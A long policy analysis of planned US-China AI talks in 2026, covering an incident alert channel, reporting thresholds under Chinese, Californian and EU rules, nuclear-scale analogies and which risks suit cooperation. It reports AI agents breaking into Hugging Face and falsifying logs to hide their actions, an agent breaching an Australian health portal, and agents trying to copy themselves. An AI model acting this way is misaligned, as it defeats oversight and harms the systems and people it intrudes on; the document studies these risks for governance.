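The two governments described the same arrangements in different words. In the table, the American wording comes from Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, and the Chinese wording comes from The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

| | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
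| **Name of the dialogue** | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| **Subject** | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| **The channel** | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| **Next exchange** | By November | In November |

The White House also announced that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", which The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) repeats. Trump told reporters he prefers it because "artificial means it's fake". In November he said Xi likes it too. But the official Chinese report of their meeting that month still used "artificial intelligence", and Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) mentioned safeguards for what Trump "called" super intelligence.

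The difference probably has little practical effect for now. US agencies have orders to use "super intelligence" as their standard term for AI, so an SI incident and an AI incident should be the same thing. But "superintelligence" has an older meaning, a system far more capable than people. An official who wanted to avoid an embarrassing disclosure could argue that a clumsy agent that had got into a hospital's computers was not "super" and fell outside the agreement. There is no sign that either government reads the text this way, but a shared definition would rule out that reading.

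### "Minimum guardrails" in Shenzhen

In a speech on 10 November, ahead of the next summit, Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also confirmed the plan for a direct alert channel.

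Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails", and that the leaders had not discussed what "minimum" meant. This is a second-hand account from a news aggregator, and its wording may be inexact. The article converts sums into yen, which suggests that it was translated from Japanese. It also quotes Trump as opposing regulations that would "control and suppress" SI, whereas VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* has "control or stifle" in what seem to be the same remarks. The phrase "minimum guardrails" may therefore have been translated from English into Japanese and back.

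Trump gave better evidence of the substance the following day, when he told reporters at the White House that he and Xi would do "some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), a report by the US public broadcaster NPR, adds that he gave no details of what these would be, when officials would negotiate them or how they would apply.

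Beijing's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions neither guardrails nor the incident channel. In it, Xi says the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. Both leaders seem to have endorsed the general idea of limiting AI's dangers, but only Trump described this as an agreement on guardrails. During the same trip, Trump promised to oppose rules that would stifle the technology.

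Bessent claimed a more specific result. He told the American channel CNBC on 20 November that the leaders had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He said "no major military operation" should begin without a human being involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. His claim goes well beyond the Lima statement on nuclear weapons, but it is weaker evidence of an agreement because, as VOA points out, it appears in no written statement released after the talks. Neither "major" nor "involved" has a public definition here, so an officer who approves 200 targets an hour on a computer's advice, or one every 18 seconds, could count as involved.

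### Did the November exchange take place?

The leaders discussed AI in Shenzhen, but the formal dialogue was due to meet separately. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) that the two sides had confirmed the dialogue for 27 November. It also reported that officials had already held several rounds of preparation, in person and online, on the agenda and participants. On 24 November, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri gave only the month of the dialogue in his Caixin article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026).

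By early December there appeared to be no public report that the meeting had happened. Officials may have held it without an announcement, since they don't always publicize working-level talks, or they may have postponed it. United Daily News reports that the two sides had agreed to meet again by the end of the year, a looser deadline than the November date in both governments' texts. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

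A related agreement between the two armed forces is also unfinished. China announced in September that the two forces would sign a memorandum on crisis communications. Officials discussed crisis communications in Washington on 2 and 3 November, but disagreement among US officials has slowed the memorandum, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). An AI incident involving a warship or a missile site could fall under both arrangements, so officials would need to know which line to use.

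### An alert with no threshold

The White House gave no start date for the incident channel, as InfoCom notes in *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). The two governments also haven't announced which incidents qualify or what information they would share. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that public statements don't cover who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

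The lack of a threshold matters most because it lets each government decide for itself whether it owed the other a warning. Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, asked in The Straits Times whether an incident would mean a stolen model, a break-in that used AI or a market crash. Different agencies would normally deal with each of these.

Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, and two Brookings Institution researchers, Kyle Chan and Melanie Sisson, suggested more specific tests to VOA. The next table applies them to two incidents from 2026. In the July break-in at Hugging Face, an American platform, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models tried to hide their actions by falsifying logs. Australia later disclosed that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

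| | Test | Hugging Face | Australian portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Triolo** | An autonomous agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country | Alert | No alert, because the portal was in a third country |
| **Chan** | Serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital | Probably no alert | Probably no alert |
| **Sisson** | Leaders should hear quickly if nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure are affected | Leaders not involved | Probably not involved |

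Sisson's test is for deciding when to involve the leaders, so it could be used alongside either of the others. She also separates accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI. The Hugging Face break-in belongs in the first group.

Triolo's threshold would produce early warnings, but perhaps too many. If agents carry out 10 million tasks a day in the two countries and one task in a million ends with an agent somewhere it has no permission to be, there would be ten alerts a day, or 3,650 a year, and officials would soon stop reading them carefully. Chan's threshold avoids this problem because it requires serious harm before an alert, but by then the harmed country may already suspect an attack.

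Such suspicion is one of the main reasons for having a channel. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, worries about agents getting into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, because it is unclear how one government would assure the other that the intrusion wasn't a deliberate attack. His concern supports a threshold that depends partly on which system the agent has entered, even if it has done no damage. That threshold would justify a call about a single agent inside a power company's control room but not about a thousand agents bypassing newspaper paywalls.

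All these tests also depend on governments finding out about incidents. Triolo says both countries would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious ones. He thinks the channel would need dedicated technical staff, perhaps at the countries' AI safety institutions, and would last only if it protected sensitive information. Trump has already signalled some reluctance to share information, saying in September that America was ahead of China and that he was "not looking to open it up".

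### Beijing's interest in shared grades

A Chinese proposal would bring classification and grading directly into the dialogue. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, discussed the November agenda in October after speaking to people close to the Chinese negotiators. 华尔街见闻's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* republished the post, which gives three possible directions for the talks:

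1. discuss standards for classifying and grading AI risks, including what counts as a major risk and which model behaviour is a serious loss of control;
2. settle which incidents the governments must report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if one of them doesn't;
3. place AI governance in a wider framework that gives China a full part and lets more countries be heard.

The order is deliberate. Yuyuan Tantian argues that the two countries cannot coordinate later if they define "major risk" differently. It also says that without reports there will be no record of cases from which to learn how risks develop.

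华尔街见闻, a Chinese financial news site, overstates the first proposal. Its summary says the two sides will jointly "draw up" (制定) the standards, but the post itself uses "discuss" (探讨). Neither government has publicly confirmed that a common scale was on the agenda, and Bessent's speech mentioned testing methods and alerts instead. The Chinese term for "major" (重大) could also cause confusion, because it is both an everyday word for something important and the name of the fourth of TC260's five levels. A Chinese negotiator who asks what counts as a "major risk" might be asking a general question or proposing a particular threshold on that scale.

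### How each side reports incidents now

China already has rules for reporting cybersecurity incidents, which took effect on 1 November 2025. The CAC issued them with a guide that divides incidents into four levels. These have the same names as the top four of TC260's five levels for AI applications, but TC260 grades an application on what it might do, while an incident is graded on what has actually happened. An application with a low grade could therefore cause a major incident.

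The next table gives some of the guide's minimum figures. Reaching any one of them is enough for the corresponding level, and the guide also has other criteria.

| Level | People whose personal data leaks | Direct economic loss | Complete outage of critical infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Extraordinarily major** | 100 million | 100 million yuan (about $14 million) | 6 hours |
| **Major** | 10 million | 20 million yuan | 2 hours |
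| **Relatively serious** | 1 million | 5 million yuan | 30 minutes |
| **General** | Fewer | Less | Shorter |

Operators of critical infrastructure must report an incident rated relatively serious or worse within one hour, and most other companies must do so within four. For incidents at the top two levels, officials must then pass the report to the national authorities within an hour.

California's SB 53 has no levels. Developers of frontier models must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. An incident is critical if it fits one of four descriptions:

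- someone gains access to a model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, results in actual harm;
- developers lose control of a model and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to produce such behaviour.

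New York's RAISE Act will give developers 72 hours from January 2027.

EU law requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The voluntary code of practice adds deadlines for a first report: two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. These deadlines seem to reflect urgency rather than the severity of the harm. Providers have five more days to report a death than a serious cybersecurity breach, presumably because a breach can spread while officials wait.

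An incident that costs 100 million yuan also reaches the top level of China's scale, "extraordinarily major", while SB 53's threshold for catastrophic property damage is about 70 times higher. If each government reported only incidents in its own top category, the US could receive many alerts from China and send almost none.

### Grading the Australian portal breach

The health portal case shows how much the rules differ in where they apply. None of the Chinese reporting duties would apply to the case as it happened, because the portal wasn't in China. OpenAI is a Californian company, so the state's law could apply to it wherever the damage occurred. The EU's duties come from offering the model in Europe, and an incident elsewhere could still be relevant to them.

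To compare the grades, suppose the same agent had broken into a health portal in Shanghai. The three versions below are invented, and the third assumes the portal is part of China's critical infrastructure.

| What the agent did | China | California | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Read test files and left** | General | Probably not reportable | Five days, if the breach counts as serious |
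| **Copied 2 million patients' records** | Relatively serious | Probably not reportable | Five days |
| **Shut the portal down for seven hours, and a patient died** | Extraordinarily major | Reportable if loss of control caused the death | Two days if the disruption was irreversible; otherwise ten for the death, or five if the breach was serious |

Everyone would treat the third version as grave. In the second, the personal data of 2 million people is enough to reach China's third-highest level, but Californian officials might never receive a report, because nobody was hurt. The developer would have to report the incident only if the agent had deceived the developer in the way the law describes, or if the wider conditions for a catastrophic risk were met.

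The reports would also come from different organisations. In China, the organisation that runs the portal must report the incident, while in California and the EU the company that built the model must do so. The hospital officials in Shanghai would know that someone had copied their records but might not know that the intruder was an AI agent. OpenAI might know that an agent had strayed from its task but not what it had taken. Each government would therefore start grading the incident with incomplete information.

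The two governments would also start at different times. A Chinese portal operator with a four-hour deadline could report an incident almost 15 days before a Californian developer with a 15-day deadline. Chinese officials might call Washington about an incident involving an American AI agent before any American official had heard of it, and if the Americans honestly said they didn't know, that could sound like a denial.

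The Hugging Face break-in would be hard to classify under California's rules, which exclude deception during an evaluation designed to produce it. OpenAI's agents were taking part in a safety exercise, but one that tested hacking, so their attempt to falsify logs might count as unexpected deception or as part of the exercise. China's scale would avoid this question because it depends on the damage, not on what the model was trying to do. For the same reason, an early sign of loss of control could get a low grade.

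The grades would differ even more for incidents involving political content. An incident can reach the top level in the Chinese guide if attackers alter a government or major news website and illegal content spreads very widely. An agent that posted slogans against the Communist Party on a state news site could therefore cause an extraordinarily major incident without injuring anyone. Californian officials would have no reason to treat the same posts on an American news site as a critical safety incident.

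### What the nuclear event scale can't settle

Governments have used a common scale for nuclear accidents, the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale, since 1990. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency designed it. The scale has seven levels, with levels 1 to 3 classed as incidents and levels 4 to 7 as accidents. Each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one below it.

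An assessor rates the event separately for its effects on people and the environment, the state of the plant's radiation barriers, and how well its layers of protection worked. The highest result becomes the rating, as in TC260's draft standard for AI applications. The country where the event happened assigns the level, and the IAEA doesn't overrule it.

This scale has a detailed manual, trained national officers and a physical quantity to measure. Japan still had to change its rating of the Fukushima accident twice in 2011:

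- **12 March:** The nuclear regulator provisionally rated it level 4, an accident with local consequences.
- **18 March:** The regulator raised the rating to level 5 for each of three reactors.
- **12 April:** The regulator combined the reactors into one event and rated it level 7, the highest level.

France's nuclear safety authority had disagreed much earlier, putting the accident at level 6 on 15 March while Japan's official rating was still 4. Both countries used the same scale but made different judgements about reactors that nobody could safely enter. The French authority was closer to the final rating, although it had less direct access to the site.

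The change was due partly to better measurements and partly to whether the event was counted as one accident or three. AI incidents would constantly raise the same counting question. Suppose 700 agents each copy 2,000 people's records. A Chinese assessor who treats these as 700 events would rate each one "general", but an assessor who adds them up would get 1.4 million people, provided the records don't overlap, and rate the incident "relatively serious".

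Even Fukushima's final rating, level 7, gave only a rough indication of the accident's size. Two Japanese bodies estimated the radioactive release at the equivalent of 370,000 and 630,000 terabecquerels of iodine-131, a difference of 70 percent. Chernobyl released about 5.2 million, between eight and 14 times as much, but it is also rated level 7 because the scale stops there.

An AI scale would be harder to apply. The United States and China could probably reach similar grades for a hospital shutdown or a regional blackout, because officials could count deaths, stolen records and hours of lost electricity. Loss of control has no comparable unit, and American and Chinese experts define it differently. The country that had the accident would also have a reason to choose the lower grade, especially if its leading AI company were responsible.

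The two governments could set up an alert channel before they agree on a full scale. They would need to negotiate only one threshold, for when to call, rather than the four boundaries of a five-level scale. The IAEA asks countries to report events at level 2 or above within 24 hours, and the first rating can be provisional. An AI alert could similarly begin with the facts the other government needs most: which systems the agent has entered, whether anyone can stop it, and whether it is still spreading. The two governments could debate the grade once the agent was under control.

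## Does common risk language make an agreement on catastrophic risk more likely?

With an alert channel, the United States and China would learn of an AI accident after it had started. To prevent accidents, they would need a broader agreement, for instance on the tests a model must pass before release. The words officials use to describe the risk may affect the chances of such an agreement, because governments tend to behave differently when they see a threat to their survival than when they see a risk to manage.

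### Threats and risks

*Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, describes how governments come to treat an issue as a threat. A leader claims that something endangers the survival of the country, or of something else people value, and that this justifies exceptional measures such as secrecy or emergency powers. If the audience accepts the claim, the leader has "securitized" the issue. The term refers to how people treat the danger, which may be real or exaggerated. "Desecuritization" means moving the issue back into ordinary politics, where people can bargain over it.

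*Securitisation and 'riskification'* (Corry, 2012) argues that when officials "riskify" an issue, they deal with the conditions that make harm possible, usually through long-term precautions, rather than with the direct causes of harm, as they do when they securitize it.

Suppose officials worry that AI agents could shut down a power grid. Officials who see this as a threat will probably name an enemy who might use such agents and try to keep that enemy from getting the technology. If they see it as a risk instead, they will ask why a blackout is possible, and may find old control software or agents with more access than they need. Both countries could fix these problems without either falling behind.

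Climate policy suggests a risk in the first approach. According to *A Well-Intentioned Curse?*, published by E-International Relations, presenting climate change as a security threat made it a matter for states and their national interests, which hindered joint action.

Xiao Qian of Tsinghua CISS sees a similar shift in AI. She writes in the center's *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (March 2026), a collection of six essays on the misuse of AI by terrorists, criminals and other non-state actors. In the past year, she writes, governments have moved from "AI safety" to "AI security", and Britain has renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. She thinks governments had domestic reasons for the change, but that it weakened the momentum for cooperation. Because Chinese has one word for safety and security, the institute's old and new names are identical in her text. Elsewhere she marks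 the difference by translating "AI security" as 安全化, the term Chinese scholars use for securitization.

### The hopeful argument

The case for a common language of risk levels has four steps:

1. Grading replaces the question of whether a rival's AI is a threat with the question of how serious a particular danger is. A moderate answer allows a moderate response.
2. Grading gives officials from both countries a common task, such as comparing tests or deciding which incidents belong at which level.
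3. Officials can agree on what to do about a danger without agreeing on why it matters.
4. Keeping small agreements builds enough trust for larger ones.

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls agreements like the one in the third step "incompletely theorized". For example, a Chinese official might want a reliable off-switch for AI agents because an uncontrolled agent would threaten the Communist Party's authority, while an American official might want one because an uncontrolled agent could hurt people and bankrupt companies. Both could require developers to show that an operator can stop an agent within ten seconds, and neither would have to accept the other's reason.

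Qi Haotian of Peking University makes a similar case in the Tsinghua CISS collection. He wants the two countries to work on specific dangerous uses of AI without first agreeing on political values or models of development. He suggests modest steps: the same basic safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, limited technical exchanges between regulators and research institutes, and unofficial discussions of hypothetical crises. He expects practical cooperation to build more trust than declarations.

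The Lima statement on nuclear weapons supports the third step, since the two leaders agreed on a practice despite very different politics. But they did so without a shared risk scale, so grading can't explain the agreement. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) recounts an older case from the early 1960s, when the United States shared basic designs with the Soviet Union for devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Both countries wanted to avoid an accidental war, and they didn't need to agree on how to grade the danger. The early devices were also simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets.

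The second step may also require more than is necessary. Bucknall and colleagues distinguish coordination, in which countries pursue a common goal separately, from collaboration, in which they work on it together. Two regulators could each run the same test on their own country's models without sharing a laboratory. They would need to agree on what counts as a pass, and shared terms would help most with that.

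### Grades from security law

Chinese regulators developed grading under cybersecurity and data laws, so extending it to AI may not stop officials from treating AI as a security matter. In his essay for Tsinghua CISS, Li Qiang lists the laws that China uses against AI misuse, including the Data Security Law, the Biosecurity Law and the Cybersecurity Law, which lawmakers amended in 2025 to cover AI. He names terrorist attacks and attempts to split the country among the dangers to national security.

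Risk language can also extend security measures instead of softening them. Corry notes that other scholars fear it makes exceptional measures permanent and extends them to dangers that are only hypothetical. A government might monitor every chatbot conversation indefinitely because one of them could someday lead to unrest.

A method's origin need not determine how officials use it, at least for low-risk applications such as tutoring apps. A low grade means that an application needs no exceptional treatment, and most AI applications would presumably get one. Corry himself regards the politics of risk as distinct from securitization, though with dangers of its own. This argument is weak for catastrophic risks, because officials would be most likely to treat an application as a matter of national survival, and keep it secret, if TC260's assessors had graded it "extraordinarily major".

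Rivals can cooperate on something they both see as a threat to survival. During the Cold War, American and Soviet scientists worked together in the Joint Verification Experiment on ways to verify nuclear tests, which helped arms control agreements progress even though both governments still saw nuclear weapons as a security issue. Xiao accepts that countries will put their own security first, and asks only that they clearly define the real national security risks of AI so that everything else isn't labelled a security risk too.

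If this reply is right, the first step of the hopeful argument matters less than it seems to. Officials can agree while still speaking of threats rather than risks, provided they fear the same event more than they fear helping each other.

### Disagreements that appear in a crisis

Vague terms can make an agreement easier to sign but harder to keep. In May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of keeping powerful models from "non-state actors", which most Americans would have taken to mean terrorists and criminals. In his essay, Li uses the term in its broadest sense, which includes companies, universities and non-governmental organisations.

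Suppose the two governments promised to prevent "misuse of AI by non-state actors", and exiles in California then used AI to write thousands of posts calling for Tibetan independence. Chinese officials could ask the United States to stop them, and American officials would reply that the posts were lawful. Each side might accuse the other of breaking the agreement. Li's definition comes from one scholar and applies only to his essay, but it shows how much two reasonable readings can differ.

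Xiao identifies a deeper disagreement about whether to judge a risk by the intentions of the people behind it or by its effects on the wider system. If a research agent built for a harmless purpose accidentally froze a bank's payments, an assessor who looked at intentions would rate the incident much less severe than one who looked at effects.

Vagueness can still be useful in what Sunstein called an incompletely theorized agreement, which specifies what the parties will do but not why. Donald Trump's reported "minimum guardrails" were not such an agreement, because they named nothing that either country would do. A promise to telephone within 24 hours if an AI agent enters a power company's control system would be a much better example.

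Officials could also look for hidden disagreements before a crisis, using the kind of imaginary cases that Qi recommends. They might describe 20 incidents and ask each side separately which ones would justify a call. If each side chose at random, with an even chance of calling in each case, their answers would still match in about ten cases. They would match in 12 or more about a quarter of the time, so 12 matches would be weak evidence of a common understanding. Eighteen would be good evidence, and negotiators could then discuss the two cases on which the sides differed.

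### The nuclear glossary

American and Chinese scientists have already written a glossary to prevent misunderstandings about nuclear security. The National Academies' *English-Chinese, Chinese-English Nuclear Security Glossary* (2008) contains about 1,000 terms. A committee of the US National Academy of Sciences and the Chinese Scientists Group on Arms Control wrote it after almost 20 years of meetings, where they had often found that interpreters alone couldn't settle what a term meant. The US Department of Energy sponsored the American side's work.

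The scientists divided the terms into three groups:

- Most terms had an obvious counterpart, so the scientists simply paired the English with the Chinese.
- Some terms had a single meaning in one language but several possible counterparts in the other. For these, the scientists agreed on a common definition and printed it in both languages.
- Others had several meanings even within one language, for example among soldiers and diplomats. Here the scientists gave the different interpretations.

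According to the National Academies, people who can't agree on what a term means should at least understand how the other side uses it and know that it may be ambiguous. This rule makes sense for AI too, because a negotiator who knows that a word has two meanings can ask which one the other side intends.

The scientists' project had one clear diplomatic result. The National Academies credit it with leading to an official glossary of key nuclear terms, which the United States, China, France, Russia and the United Kingdom presented to a 2015 conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

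The scientists' glossary didn't lead to limits on weapons. In 2013, five years after it came out, a Pacific Forum agenda for a dialogue with Chinese and American speakers still included the question of how far the American and Russian arsenals would have to shrink before China would join arms control talks. An agenda is weak evidence of what governments were thinking, but China and the United States still have no treaty limiting their nuclear arsenals. The main obstacle was that China had far fewer warheads than the other two countries and saw little reason to accept limits alongside them, rather than any misunderstanding over terms.

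The precedent therefore gives modest support to the idea that common risk language makes agreement more likely. Common definitions helped officials talk, and eventually helped five governments publish something together, but they didn't change what any of those governments wanted. The process was also slow, with seven years between the two glossaries. TC260 has published three versions of its AI framework in two years, so if AI negotiators took as long, their definitions could be out of date by the time they agreed on them.

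### Limits that would cost ground

The results of the September summit might be close to the most that current US-China relations could accommodate, according to Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, VOA reports. The United States has a lead in AI to protect and China has a realistic hope of catching up, so neither government wants limits that might decide the race.

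Events since then mostly support him. The Shenzhen summit in November produced general statements but no published limit on AI development. The next day, CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) listed new American restrictions on AI chips among the problems that could test the improved relationship.

A simple model shows why a common risk language doesn't remove this obstacle. The next table gives invented scores for how good each result would be for one government, from 0 (worst) to 4 (best).

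| Proposed limit | Both adopt it | Only this government adopts it | Only the other government adopts it | Neither adopts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A cap on the most capable models** | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| **Safeguards against helping terrorists build weapons** | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Each government does better by refusing the cap, whatever the other does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the other accepts, and 1 instead of 0 if the other refuses. Both therefore refuse and get 1, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both accepted. A common risk scale might convince them that the danger is real, but each would still be tempted to let the other slow down alone.

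Weapons safeguards are different because terrorists could attack the country whose company trained the model, so each government does better by adopting them even if the other doesn't. An agreement still raises the score from 2 to 4, because without one terrorists could use the other country's models.

Zheng Lefeng, a doctoral researcher at Tsinghua CISS, gives three reasons why misuse by non-state actors is a promising subject for talks. Both countries face the danger, the subject is fairly technical and less ideological than others, and the aim is to restrict the most dangerous uses of AI rather than hold back the other country's development. His argument fits the second row of the table. But he warns that cooperation between the two countries would be necessary but not sufficient, because AI resources are spread across many countries and dangerous users can go wherever the rules are weakest.

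The scores for weapons safeguards may be too optimistic for Chinese companies, which publish their models' weights more often than the leading American ones. A serious safeguard might require them to delay or cancel a release, at a real commercial cost. Xiao proposes grading capabilities, so that developers could release general reasoning and coding abilities openly but restrict models with proven capabilities related to weapons or advanced deception. This would reduce the cost, but it isn't a complete solution, because one set of weights usually contains all of a model's abilities, and a developer can't publish a model's coding ability without also publishing its knowledge of dangerous chemistry.

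McGuire still thinks dialogue could help both governments understand the risks of advanced AI and build some confidence between them. Sam Bresnick of CSET considers a conversation about risk the most realistic short-term goal. He wants each country to explain how it sees the dangers and what it can do about them within its own system. Common terms would help with this, even if they never led to limits on anyone's models.

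### Checking a promise

Even a clear promise is of little use if the other side can't verify that it is being kept. If Chinese officials said that every model in the top risk grade had passed a safety test, American officials would have to take their word for it, and Chinese officials would have the same problem with an American promise.

Precise language helps here because inspectors can only check a claim they understand. Bucknall and colleagues distinguish evaluation, which discovers facts about a system, from verification, which confirms or refutes a claim about it. For example, finding out what data a developer used to train a model is evaluation, and checking the developer's claim that it used a particular dataset is verification. "This model is low risk" is a poor claim to verify because it depends on judgement. "The developer trained this model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations" is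 better because inspectors could in principle check it against records from the chips.

Methods for verifying the use of computing power are still at an early stage, according to Bucknall and colleagues. Mathematical proofs that software behaves as intended don't yet work for language models or complex agents. Cooperation on verification also has dangers. Inspectors in a data centre might learn how its owners protect it. A government that helped design a checking device could hide a flaw in it that let its own companies fake compliance. Publishing the design and paying people to find flaws would reduce this danger.

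The next table summarises the four areas of cooperation the team compared. The team judged it easier to cooperate on verification research and common protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations.

| Area | What the countries would do | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| **Verification research** | Develop ways to confirm claims about models and data centres | Revealing secrets, or building in a hidden flaw |
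| **Protocols** | Write common procedures, such as a definition of an AI incident | Governments promoting their own interests at the expense of the science |
| **Infrastructure** | Share computers or software for safety research | A rival misusing or tampering with them |
| **Evaluations** | Develop tests or run them together | Revealing sensitive knowledge, or techniques that make a model more capable |

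Common risk levels and incident definitions fall under protocols, an area the researchers consider suitable for cooperation because officials mostly write down what everyone already knows and so give little away. That is encouraging, but a text that reveals nothing new may also change little. The researchers compared the dangers of cooperation and left its benefits for later work. None of them lists a Chinese institution as an employer, so Chinese officials might weigh the dangers differently.

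Some agreements don't need inspections. The American government didn't need to inspect Soviet missiles to benefit from sharing a safety device. Similarly, an alert about a runaway AI agent helps the country that receives it even if nobody can check whether the sender reports every incident.

### Which risks are the best candidates?

A risk is a good subject for agreement if both governments fear it, neither would lose much advantage by addressing it, and each can see at least part of what the other does. The next table applies these tests to five risks.

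| Danger | Do both governments fear it? | Would the remedy cost ground? | Could they check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Terrorists using AI to make weapons** | Yes | Little, though more for open-weight developers | Partly, by testing released models |
| **AI agents accidentally entering critical systems** | Yes | Little, if the remedy is a warning | Partly, because the victim may notice |
| **Developers losing control of their most capable models** | Yes, to some extent | A great deal, if the remedy is to slow down | Hardly, before release |
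| **Cyberattacks by governments** | Each fears the other's | A great deal | Seldom |
| **Political manipulation** | Yes, but they disagree about what it is | It depends on the definition | Hardly |

These objections are weakest when the risk is terrorists using AI to develop weapons. Each government has a reason to prevent such an attack even if the other does nothing. Each can also test many of the other country's models without sending inspectors, because anyone can download an open-weight model or question a public chatbot. The main difficulty is that good tests contain sensitive knowledge. The governments could therefore promise to test for the same danger but keep their test questions secret, which would make it harder to compare results.

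Accidental intrusions by AI agents are almost as promising a subject for agreement, at least on warnings. Both governments would want to know quickly if an attack on a hospital or a power company was a mistake. But a warning would reveal something about the company that built the agent, so the government that has to send it may hesitate.

State cyberattacks and political manipulation are much poorer candidates for agreement. The skills a government fears in a rival's hackers are also useful to its own, so a limit would require both sides to give up something they value. Xiao counts AI-generated disinformation among the near-term risks that most countries recognise, but sharing that label would do little to help them agree on whether a particular political message was disinformation, guidance or free speech.

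Loss of control is the hardest case to place. Both governments have reason to fear it, but the most direct remedy may be to slow or stop training, which is the kind of limit that McGuire's argument rules out for now. Steps that don't limit training are more realistic. Bucknall and colleagues think that jointly evaluating the systems that monitor and restrain AI would be less dangerous for countries than jointly evaluating the models themselves. For instance, Chinese and American engineers could compare how reliably their monitoring software detects an agent trying to copy itself, without revealing how capable their best agents are.
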